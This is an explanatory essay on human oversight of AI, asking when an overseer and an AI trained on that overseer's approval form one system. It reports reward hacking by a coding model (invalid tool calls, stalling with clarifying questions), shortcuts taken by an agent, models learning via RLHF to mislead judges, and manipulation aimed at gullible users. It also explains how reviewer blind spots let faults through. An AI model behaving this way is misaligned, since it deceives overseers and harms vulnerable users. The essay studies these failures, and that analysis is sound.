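# When a human overseer and an AI should be analysed as a single goal-directed system

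## The overseer, the AI and the feedback between them

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people check what an AI system does and stop or correct it when it goes wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines it broadly as any mechanism by which a person monitors, validates, intervenes in or overrides an automated system. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Users do most of the work of overseeing commercial chatbots and agents, and vendors ask them to double-check answers and approve actions. An overseer is the person whose approval, rating or correction serves as a check on the AI's work.

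In many products, developers also train the AI on the overseer's verdicts, so the AI shifts toward whatever overseers approve. Meanwhile, the overseer spends the working day reading the AI's output, which shapes what that person expects and notices. When each influences the other, it is no longer obvious that the AI is an agent and the overseer is a check on it. The two might be better described as one system pursuing one goal. "The pair" refers to the overseer and the AI together and does not imply that they form one agent.

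### What an overseer does

Software development offers the clearest current case. A coding agent is an AI system that writes code and acts on the developer's behalf, for instance by running commands or reading files. Partway through a task, it may stop and ask for permission, which the developer grants or refuses. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who work this way. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Because the same developer can review code carefully but approve some actions with little scrutiny, anyone assessing oversight has to specify which decisions they mean.

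It also has to specify what happens if the person does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human "gate", whose contribution is needed for the process to yield a decision, as with a mandatory sign-off, from a human "switch", who can stop or alter a process that otherwise runs by itself, as with a veto window. Neither role guarantees a check. Baum and Laux reserve "human overseer" for someone with the preparation and opportunity to monitor operations and intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. By that standard, a person who must click "approve" on every item and does so without judgement is a gate but not an overseer. The broader definition above includes anyone whose verdict is supposed to be a check, so whether it is one has to be established in the assessment.

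One person often holds several of these positions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats "user" and "overseer" as roles. For example, a radiologist may use a diagnostic system, override its errors and report a pattern of errors to someone further up.

### Reward and training on human feedback

A reward signal is a number that a training process attaches to what an AI does, and that the process then adjusts the AI to increase. A simple version comes from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and displays a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the idea with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion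 earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is above zero exactly when *p* exceeds 25%. A model that maximises this reward will therefore make a suggestion when acceptance is at least that likely and otherwise stay silent. Cursor's working formula is more complicated, but the illustration brings out something general. The correctness of the code appears nowhere in it. Acceptance stands in for correctness, and the substitution is only as good as the programmer's judgement.

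Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, usually learn from people less directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the three standard steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between alternative answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Finally, the first model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Human judgements therefore reach the AI through a model trained to imitate them. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns of over-optimisation, where further training raises the score without improving the answers.

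Human feedback is now one of several parts of training. Developers also use verifiable rewards, which come from tasks where a program can check the result. This matters for the overseer and AI as a pair because human approval shapes less of an agent's behaviour when the agent learned mostly from automatic tests rather than ratings.

Giving an AI feedback does not amount to checking its work, even though the same rating may serve to teach it or to catch its mistakes. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", accepts that people who help a machine improve are part of a real loop, but adds that "learning loops are not designed to provide oversight".

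### The reward loop at two speeds

The reward loop, which runs at two speeds, is the cycle in which the overseer's verdicts train or steer the AI and the AI's output influences later verdicts.

During a working session, the AI's parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed, but its behaviour can change because everything said so far feeds into the next output. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes models adapting this way over the course of a dialogue and notes that they can exploit a reward signal as they do so. A developer who rejects a sweeping rewrite and asks for small edits will probably get small edits for the rest of the session. The developer's behaviour shifts too. Mitchell and colleagues point to anchoring, the tendency to agree with a recommendation seen before forming a view, and to approval fatigue, in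 which people who face repeated prompts stop paying attention to what they approve.

Across training rounds, the parameters themselves change. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer. Each cycle gathers users' responses, distils them into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it for regressions and releases the new version, all in about five hours. The "slow" loop can therefore run more than once a day. It differs from the fast loop mainly in reach, since a new version goes out to users who never gave the feedback behind it. It also pools the verdicts of very many people, so no single Composer user has much influence over the model. An analysis of one overseer and one AI fits best where the verdicts of that overseer, or of a small team, have substantial influence on training.

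The Composer work also gives two examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers did not intend. Cursor at first discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty. Later it began putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues are fairly relaxed about this. They argue that real users, who want their work done, expose tricks that would simply raise the score in a simulation.

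That reassurance depends on users noticing. Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential feedback loop that could prevent this. A tired overseer approves whatever reads fluently, the developer counts the approval as success, and training then favours confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which tire or lull the overseer further. They do not report having observed the full loop. There is better evidence for the AI's effect on the person. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants in which interacting with AI amplified people's biases more than interacting with other people did. The participants were not reviewing code, so the size of the effect may differ there.

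### A reviewer and a coding agent

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer accepts or rejects software changes proposed by a coding agent, and the agent's developers use the acceptances as reward. At first the reviewer accepts 95% of the good changes and 20% of the bad ones. A year later the reviewer still accepts 95% of the good changes, but now accepts 80% of the bad ones.

| | Good changes accepted | Bad changes accepted |
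|---|---|---|
| At first | 95% | 20% |
| A year later | 95% | 80% |

The reviewer accepts good changes as often as before, so an agent that proposed only good changes would receive the same average reward. But the reviewer now accepts more bad changes. Suppose each acceptance gives a reward of 1 and each rejection gives 0. At the start, a good change receives 0.95 on average and a bad one 0.20, a gap of 0.75. After a year, a bad change receives 0.80 on average, and the gap is 0.15. The reviewer still decides which changes are accepted, but the training signal distinguishes good work from bad only a fifth as strongly.

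In the example, we know by stipulation which changes are good. Real records seldom contain that information, which makes them harder to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths of reviewers' experience. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in those projects fell. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, and the drop in comments supports it. But they had no measure of code quality, and if the agents had improved, more approval would have been the right response.

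Approval rates alone are not enough to distinguish a failing check from a better agent. In the invented figures, if half of all proposed changes are good, overall acceptance climbs from 57.5% to 87.5% over the year. Acceptance would climb identically if the reviewer's standards stayed the same and the share of good changes rose from 50% to 90%.

Even all four figures together are not enough to determine the cause. Training may have taught the agent what gets past this reviewer. The agent may have become more capable in general, and its remaining mistakes may be subtler. Or the reviewer may have too much to read.

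### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Faced with the reviewer after a year, an observer might say that the two "have become one system". That could mean any of the following:

- The pair thinks as one system: the judgement forms across the person and the machine together.
- The pair pursues a goal as one system.
- The AI has absorbed the overseer: the verdicts follow what the AI's training optimises it to elicit, and no longer follow the quality of the work.

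Whether the overseer and the AI think as one is a question for distributed cognition, which studies thinking as a process spread over people, tools and records. Baum and Laux propose testing whether the person could have reached the same judgement by independent means. A judge who weighs a computer's risk score against the rest of the case could have, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality overlay could not. Baum and Laux call the surgeon's arrangement hybrid. They hold that whether an arrangement is hybrid does not depend on whether the person acts as a gate or a switch, and they decline to infer joint agency from it.

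A system is goal-directed if a goal predicts its behaviour well and it would behave differently if its actions had different effects. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) contrast a firm, which resets its prices when it learns that customers respond to them differently, with a rock blocking a pipe, which would stay put if the pipe were wider. A group can also be goal-directed. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) note that an organised group may consist of agents and also be capable of agency in its own right, so the overseer can still be an agent within a pair that acts as one. Theories of joint agency set further conditions for two parties to act together.

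A pair that works well may meet both descriptions without any absorption. The surgeon sees through the overlay, and surgeon and machine adjust together to whatever happens during the operation. If the surgeon stops when the display conflicts with other signs, the surgeon is still checking the machine. The early reviewer could be in the same position, sharing notes and test results with the agent to produce working software while rejecting 80% of the bad changes.

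Absorption can also occur without a shared goal. If the agent has learned in training which phrasing gets this reviewer to click "accept", the agent alone may be pursuing acceptance, using the reviewer as its instrument. Kenton and colleagues note that people can be almost perfectly agentic in some settings and "manipulable like tools in others".

The three affect one another in practice. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care clinician who has used a warning system for so long that their sense of danger follows its model. The clinician can still override an alert, but judges it using concepts learned from the system. Close integration is therefore a reason to look for absorption, but doesn't prove it.

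### Choosing the unit of analysis

The unit of analysis is the set of people and things whose behaviour an explanation treats as one system. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on AI agents in science should take the human-agent pair as its unit, because most of that research examines what the agents can do by themselves. They cite a finding that AI-assisted research produces three times as many papers but covers a 5% narrower range of topics, which no test of the AI alone would have revealed. Their proposal is about what to study, so a researcher could adopt it and still conclude that the pair contains two agents.

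Analysing parts separately when they should be treated as one system, or the reverse, can hide things. Kenton and colleagues show how a goal can be missed in the actor-critic system, a standard design in reinforcement learning. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and its objective is accuracy. The actor follows those estimates. Neither has the objective of obtaining reward, but together they steer towards it. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent seems reasonable, but it leads to the false conclusion that the system is not trying to influence its surroundings or its reward. A coarser diagram that treats the whole system as one agent avoids this error. The reviewer and the coding agent might likewise form a system that reliably increases the amount of accepted code, even though the reviewer only wants to clear the queue and would never endorse that aim.

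Merging the parts carries the opposite risk. Kenton and colleagues also apply their method to a person and a robot that share a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. The person knows what they prefer, but the robot has to work it out from what the person does. The method assigns every decision to a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues count as an error because there are two agents who happen to want the same thing. In oversight this error would be serious, because it would leave out the person who can still say no. Saying no to bad changes is the reason for having a reviewer, and even in the bad year the reviewer turns down one in five.

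The choice of what to record can accidentally determine whether an overseer and an AI look like a single agent. If a log lists only the changes that went into the software, it omits the reviewer's refusals, and any reviewer will look like part of the agent. Kenton and colleagues warn that whether agents can be found in a model may depend on how detailed the model is.

An assessment therefore begins with how people and machines actually do the work, including any refusals. It then traces how the overseer's approval influences the AI and how the AI influences the overseer. The next step is to determine whether the pair meets the conditions for joint agency, whether it responds to changed circumstances as one agent would, and which goal its decisions serve. The assessment ends with the practical questions of how much the overseer still checks the AI, how to detect the loss of that check, who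 is responsible for the results, and whether the single-agent description is useful enough to keep.

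## Observing how overseers and machines do the work together

The assessment starts with observation, because a job description may not show how an overseer works in practice. A reviewer may have the power to reject any change to the code, but may in practice read a summary that the coding agent wrote, see that the tests passed and click "accept". Much of the method comes from Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist who studied ship navigators and airline pilots in the 1980s and 1990s. His subjects had no AI, but they and their instruments reached judgements together, which made it similarly hard to say whose judgements they were.

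### A ship's navigation team

In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) describes the navigation team of a US Navy ship he calls the *Palau*. His job as a civilian scientist for the Navy gave him access to the bridge, and he transcribed the team's conversations from audio recordings. He had planned to study how individuals think at work, but after his first period at sea he realised how much of the thinking was spread over the team, and he made the team his unit of analysis.

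In open water one sailor can usually navigate alone. Near a port the calculations can become too much for one person, and a team takes over. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, a set of reviews of the book, lay out the cycle, which a team of up to ten people repeats about every three minutes:

1. Two observers, one on each side of the ship, find three landmarks through an alidade, a telescopic sight with a compass scale, and read off the direction (the bearing) of each.
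2. They report the bearings over the intercom to a recorder on the bridge.
3. The recorder writes the bearings in a log and repeats them aloud.
4. The plotter sets each bearing on a hoey, a tool like a protractor, and draws it as a line on the chart. The ship lies in the small triangle where the three lines cross.

Each bearing places the ship somewhere on a line through the landmark. Two such lines cross at a point even if one is wrong. A third helps expose the mistake, because three accurate lines almost meet, while an inaccurate one makes the triangle between them larger. If an observer misreads the bearing of a landmark two nautical miles away by 3°, the line misses the ship's true position by about 190 metres (2 × 1,852 m × sin 3° ≈ 194 m).

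No member of the team does all of this. The observer reads a three-digit number and does not have to consider what it means for the ship. The plotter turns numbers into directions without having to find the landmarks. Some senior sailors understand every job, but Keller and Bazerman point out that nobody is aware of everything happening at any one moment.

The team also catches mistakes that its members would miss alone. Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, watched navigators on several ships. The teams made surprisingly many errors but corrected nearly all of them before passing on the results. Seifert and Hutchins argue that to catch an error, someone must have access to it or its effects, know enough to recognise it, be paying attention, and look at the work from a perspective that makes the error stand out.

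Because sailors happen to start by taking bearings and move up to plotting them, a plotter who receives a bad bearing usually knows the observer's job from experience. Some ships also have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who does none of the calculations and watches for mistakes.

These arrangements have drawbacks. The evaluator could have been helping with the calculations, and may notice an error later than someone doing them would. If observers thought more about what their numbers were for, they would be better at spotting an implausible bearing, but their expectations might also affect their readings. Hutchins later simulated groups of communicating networks and concluded that more communication is not always better.

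### A cockpit's memory for speeds

Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, also from 1995, applies the same approach to two pilots landing an MD-80 airliner. As the aircraft slows, the crew must extend panels called slats and flaps, which change the shape of the wing. Each setting has a minimum safe speed that depends on the aircraft's weight, so the crew needs the right speeds for each landing and has to act on them at the right moments.

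About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, the pilot who is not flying reads the plane's weight from a display, say 121,600 pounds. A booklet has a card for roughly every 2,000 pounds, and the pilot posts the one for 122,000 where both pilots can see it. The card lists 227 knots as the minimum speed with slats and flaps in, 177 with only the slats out, and 128 as the landing speed with the flaps at 40°. The pilot reads the speeds aloud, and both pilots slide markers called speed bugs to those speeds on the rims of their airspeed dials.

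After that, neither pilot has to remember the numbers. When the needle nears a marker, the pilot flying calls for the next wing setting, and the other pilot moves the lever. On the final approach, the pilot who is not flying calls out if the speed is more than five knots off target, so the pilot flying can look at other things.

Hutchins thinks it is a mistake to call the markers a memory aid, as people usually do, because the pilots' own memories are no better than before. With the markers, pilots only have to see whether a needle is close to a marker, instead of recalling a speed, reading the dial and comparing the two numbers. He concludes that "the memory function is now a property of a larger system". Saying that the cockpit remembers its speeds means that the crew and the instruments together store the speeds and produce them when they matter.

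The crew's checks depend on the same arrangement. Before landing, each pilot compares the markers on one dial with those on the other and with the card. This will catch a misplaced marker but not a wrong card, because both pilots would have copied the same wrong speeds. To find that mistake, someone has to compare the weight printed on the card with the weight on the display a few inches above it.

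Hutchins had observed more than 100 flights from the cockpit, but he describes a deliberately simplified version of the standard procedure. He explains how the checks work and does not say how often they fail.

### Following one piece of information

Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000), in *Distributed cognition*, call this kind of fieldwork cognitive ethnography. It combines interviews, taking part in the work, and audio and video recording. It concentrates on events to learn how people use what they know. Hollan and colleagues also expected automatic records of computer use to become an important source, and a coding agent's logs are such records.

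Analysts need to watch people use a machine, because manuals and specifications leave out some of the ways they use it. For example, the base of one airspeed marker is about ten knots wide, so pilots know they are within five knots of the target if the needle touches any part of it. The designers never planned this use, and an engineer told Hutchins that the specifications did not state the width. When aircraft makers replaced the round dials with digital tapes, they inadvertently removed features that pilots relied on. Hollan and colleagues blame this on a lack of such observational studies. They also insist that observers need technical expertise in the work to understand what they see.

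For an overseer and an AI, the method is to pick one piece of information and follow it from medium to medium. At each stage the observer notes who can change it, who can stop it and what may go unseen. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example also gives the coding agent its tasks. A trace of one software change might look like this:

| Where the information is | Who can change it | Who can stop it | What may go unseen |
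|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Reviewer | Reviewer | Requirements that seemed too obvious to write down |
| Plan | Agent and reviewer | Reviewer | Whether the agent later follows it |
| Agent's actions | Agent | Reviewer, if watching | Most of the intermediate steps |
| Changed code | Agent and reviewer | Reviewer | Anything the reviewer skims |
| Test results | Whoever writes the tests, perhaps the agent | Reviewer | Faults that no test covers |
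| Verdict | Reviewer | A second reviewer, if there is one | The reasons for accepting |
| Training data | The agent's developers | The agent's developers | Whether the accepted code was any good |

In this trace the agent writes the code, much of the plan and perhaps the tests. If it misunderstood the task, all three may agree and still be wrong, so a reviewer who only compares them with one another could miss the mistake. To find it, the reviewer has to check them against something the agent did not produce, such as the original request or a customer's experience of the program.

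The trace alone does not determine where the system ends. In their book on engineering human-machine systems, *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005), Erik Hollnagel and David Woods offer a practical rule. They treat people and technology as one unit, a joint cognitive system, and study how well it keeps control of a process. Something belongs inside the system's boundary if it matters to that control and the system can manage it. An aircraft's instruments meet both conditions, but the weather is outside the boundary because the crew cannot control it, even though it matters a great deal.

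The boundary therefore depends on which process the analyst is studying. The reviewer and the coding agent both belong to the unit that controls software production, but if the process is the agent's own behaviour, the reviewer belongs to the controlling unit and the agent is what that unit has to control. Both descriptions can be true of the same work. Someone who calls the pair a joint cognitive system has chosen a function for it, but still has to find out whether the pair pursues that function as a goal.

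### Fieldwork with AI agents

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists were testing how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex performed ordinary laboratory tasks. The laboratory team ran the agents under set conditions and then examined their outputs, logs and failures, but did not watch them continuously.

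One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the flies. The agent's answer fell within the permitted margin, and at first the scientists thought it had succeeded. Then they looked at the procedure and found that the agent had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the average. If five flies moved at 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 millimetres a second, for instance, using only the middle fly would give the correct mean of 10, and nobody could detect the shortcut from the answer.

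Another task was to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. As a quick check, the lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate. The plot can expose a serious mix-up in the data, but the legs will still appear to alternate if every label is shifted by one video frame. An agent can cause this shift without crashing the program if it carelessly moves data between the programming languages Python, which numbers items from zero, and MATLAB, which numbers them from one.

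The team also argued over how much of the method to put into the agent's instructions. The project's supervisor worried that detailed instructions could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that the agent's success would be partly due to the scientists' own method. With sparse instructions, the agent had to supply more of the method itself, which made its assumptions easier to see. The quality of an agent's output can therefore be a poor guide to how much of the thinking the agent did.

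Passi and Singh report individual cases but not how often such failures happen. The laboratory was also unusually demanding, because the experts had reference answers and were looking for faults. An ordinary user has less information, and a full log may not help much. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

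*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 software developers, held in July and August 2025 and lasting about an hour each. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the work with it, watching it run and reviewing the result. They rarely watched it run. Sometimes developer and agent revised the plan together. When an agent kept misunderstanding the task, one developer wrote the crucial piece of code and left the rest to the agent.

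Many developers took shortcuts when reviewing the agent's work. They skimmed, treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They tended to trust the agent when the work was unfamiliar to them. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit". In Seifert and Hutchins's terms, this reviewer had access to any errors and was paying attention, but lacked the knowledge to recognise many of them, whereas a navy plotter checking a bearing would usually have that knowledge.

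Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their answers were similar. This check is useful if the agents tend to make different mistakes. If they share a blind spot, they can agree and both be wrong, as two airspeed dials can when they are set from the same card.

One developer read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while others let agents "run wild" on prototypes. The amount of checking depended heavily on what the code was for, so an observer who watched a developer only while prototyping would get a misleading picture of how much that developer checks in other work.

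The interviews are limited evidence of practice because people may not remember or admit how they review code, and 12 of the 17 worked at the same company as the interviewers. Each developer was interviewed only once, so the study cannot show whether attention or skill declined over time. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, which may be why they seldom watched the agents run. Mitchell and colleagues cite the study as early evidence that people mostly engage with coding agents quickly and automatically. Dhanorkar and colleagues are more sympathetic and regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much to inspect. Passi is an author of both papers and of the laboratory report, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among three separate teams.

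Other researchers have observed the work more directly. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) studied 20 experienced developers, who brought their own coding tasks to 90-minute sessions. *ParallelPilot* (2026) interviewed developers who run several agents at once, and invited them to share their screens and explain what they watched, skimmed or ignored. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, 13 of whom listed subtle bugs that pass review among their main concerns.

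### The extended mind and the coupling objection

If a developer depends on an agent all day, one could argue that the agent has become part of the developer's mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the best-known argument for claims of this kind in *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries and sets off too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. They conclude that Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

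They do not extend this to every useful object. Otto's notebook qualifies because he relies on it constantly, can easily get at the information and automatically trusts what he finds. They add, with less confidence, that he must have consciously accepted the information in the past.

A coding agent could be as constant and convenient as Otto's notebook, but the condition of trust is hard to reconcile with oversight. Otto does not check his notebook against anything, and someone who accepted an agent's code in the same way would no longer be overseeing it. The more fully an agent's output meets this condition, the less the person checks it. As with approvals, this can vary from one kind of output to another. Newly written code would also fail the condition of past acceptance, since the developer has not seen it before.

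Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reject the argument in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2008). They accept that people and objects can influence each other closely, but deny that this makes the object part of the thinking. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the temperature of the room changes, and the heating responds to the strip, but the bending happens only in the strip. Otto's notebook may likewise affect his thinking constantly without being part of it. Adams and Aizawa ask for an independent account of what makes a process cognitive. They doubt that a notebook would qualify, partly because its marks mean something only by human convention.

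Clark has replied that he never claimed the notebook thinks by itself, only that it is part of a larger system that does. The dispute is then about what "cognitive" means, which observing developers cannot settle. Whichever side is right, an assessor can still use the objection as a warning that two things can strongly influence each other and still be separate.

Even if Clark and Chalmers are right that Otto's mind includes his notebook, their argument does not imply that his goals change or that he and the notebook form a new agent with its own goal. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because the notebook is not trained to win Otto's approval.

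### Shared work without a shared goal

Fieldwork can show that people and machines share the processing behind a judgement. An observer can trace the judgement back through the instructions, plan, code and tests and find that no participant could have reached it in the same way alone. Shared processing does not show that they share a goal. In a criminal trial, the lawyers, witnesses and exhibits all contribute to the verdict, even though the prosecution and the defence want opposite results.

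The difference is easy to overlook in Hutchins's examples because presumably everyone aboard wants to reach port safely. But Keller and Bazerman observe that the sailors' tasks do not arise from needs they personally feel, which leaves open why the sailors commit to them and how strongly. They add that military discipline is not a sufficient explanation, because crews on commercial ships and yachts navigate in much the same way.

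The goal is even less obvious for the reviewer and the coding agent. The agent may be working towards good software or towards whatever this reviewer accepts. Both aims usually call for the same code, so an observer would record the same sequence of events. The aims call for different code when the reviewer would accept bad code or reject good code, and an observer who only watches has to wait for such a case and then recognise it.

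Observation alone cannot settle whether the agent has absorbed the overseer, for the same reason that approval rates cannot. Field notes can narrow the search by identifying where the reviewer relies on something the agent wrote, such as a plan, a test or a summary. In those places, training on past approvals could have influenced the next verdict.

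## How training on approval fits the AI to its overseer

An overseer who misses a certain kind of fault will approve work that contains it, so a model trained on that approval can come to fit the overseer's blind spots as well as their standards. Neither the model nor its developers have to intend this.

### How a blind spot enters the training

The hypothetical reviewer at first accepted 95% of the coding agent's good changes and 20% of its bad ones. Suppose one bad change in eight mishandles rare inputs, which the reviewer seldom checks. The reviewer accepts 90% of these bad changes and 10% of the others, which gives the same 20% overall (⅛ × 90% + ⅞ × 10%).

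Each time the reviewer accepts a change, training makes similar changes more likely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this process. Training multiplies the share of each kind of output by *e*^(β × reward), then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%. The number β measures how hard training pushes towards reward and away from the model's original behaviour. If the reward is the chance of acceptance, half of the agent's changes are good at the start, and β is about 4.87, the agent's work shifts like this:

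| Kind of change | Chance of acceptance | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 95% | 50% | 89.9% |
| Bad, mishandles rare inputs | 90% | 6.25% | 8.8% |
| Bad in other ways | 10% | 43.75% | 1.3% |

The agent is now much better, since only a tenth of its changes are bad. But seven-eighths of those bad changes have the fault that the reviewer tends to miss, so the reviewer accepts 80% of them. The reviewer in the earlier example also accepted 80% of bad changes after a year, but here the reviewer has not changed.

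The calculation leaves out what the agent knows or wants. The reviewer's verdicts barely distinguish faults that appear only on rare inputs from good work, so training on those verdicts barely discourages such faults. An agent that was trying to deceive the reviewer might leave much the same record, so the record alone is not evidence of intent. The record also does not show that the reviewer and the agent have become a single agent, because the reviewer has the same aims as before and still rejects most of the faults they can see.

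Training of this kind only amplifies things the model already does sometimes. If the agent had never mishandled rare inputs, training could not have made it do so more often.

### When raters prefer agreement

The best-studied blind spot is a liking for agreement. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm what the user says or implies even when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues explain how it can increase when developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers.

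In the usual method, one answer's score exceeds another's by the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer it. If raters choose an answer that repeats the user's mistake over one that corrects it 60% of the time, the agreeing answer scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Under light training, sycophancy rises if the average of these log-odds over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer is positive.

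A reward model can favour correction even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 55% of the time in each of nine pairs but only 5% of the time in a tenth. Its average log-odds of winning are (9 × 0.20 − 2.94)/10, or about −0.11, so the reward model favours correction.

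Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They also had a model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of replies increased, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the rest. The same reward can therefore make a model more sycophantic on some questions and more truthful on others.

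Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, the bias should be worse when the same person writes the request and rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it. It would apply to a reviewer who sets the coding agent's tasks and then judges the results, who would probably still have any misunderstanding that went into the instructions.

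Another proposal is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. This requires a reliable way to detect endorsement, which people often express indirectly. A model trained against an unreliable detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

### Raters with fixed errors

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on real people. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. For 250 problems of each type, people then judged outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

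Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions, one trained on evaluations of this task and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the data set. This imitated the students, who in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

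| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Actual correctness hardly improved. The programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become lazier. But those programs were harder to read, so the judges relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One program passed all four of a judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

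These results call for caution. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind them and found that the reward models for the question task were never given the passage. The model being trained was given such a short extract that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from it, so it could learn only to sound right. When they supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

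Wen replied to them that the missing information was deliberate. Even so, the question-answering figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in ordinary training. They better show what happens when whoever gives the reward cannot see the evidence. A reviewer who judges a software change from the agent's own summary is in a similar position. Missing information also affects the programming result, though less severely, because the training setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Nobody has repeated that experiment with the full descriptions. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study either. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and question only how far this experiment demonstrates it.

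An obvious remedy is to reward correct work instead of approved work. Wen and colleagues tried this too, using the answer key for the questions and the full set of tests for the programs. Correctness rose, and the models misled judges far less often than after training on the imperfect rewards. But a more accurate agent may still be hard to oversee. The new reward did not encourage clear explanations, so the question-answering model's arguments were often unconvincing and left judges unsure.

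This remedy also depends on a complete answer key. The reward in the main programming experiment was itself an automatic check, but it used only two tests, so it could miss errors much as a hurried reviewer could.

### Raters who differ

A fault that only a few raters miss is harmless if the model treats all raters alike, because the other raters will penalise it. But a model that can tell raters apart can earn approval from the careful ones with good work and from the susceptible ones in some other way.

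Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this behaviour experimentally in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained models over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, users described a problem such as substance abuse and wanted encouragement to continue. When they made just 2% of the users gullible and inclined to reward such encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users while advising everyone else appropriately. It identified the gullible users from cues in the background information about each user.

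The trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity because so few users were susceptible. A good average over all users can hide the model's exploitation of one group.

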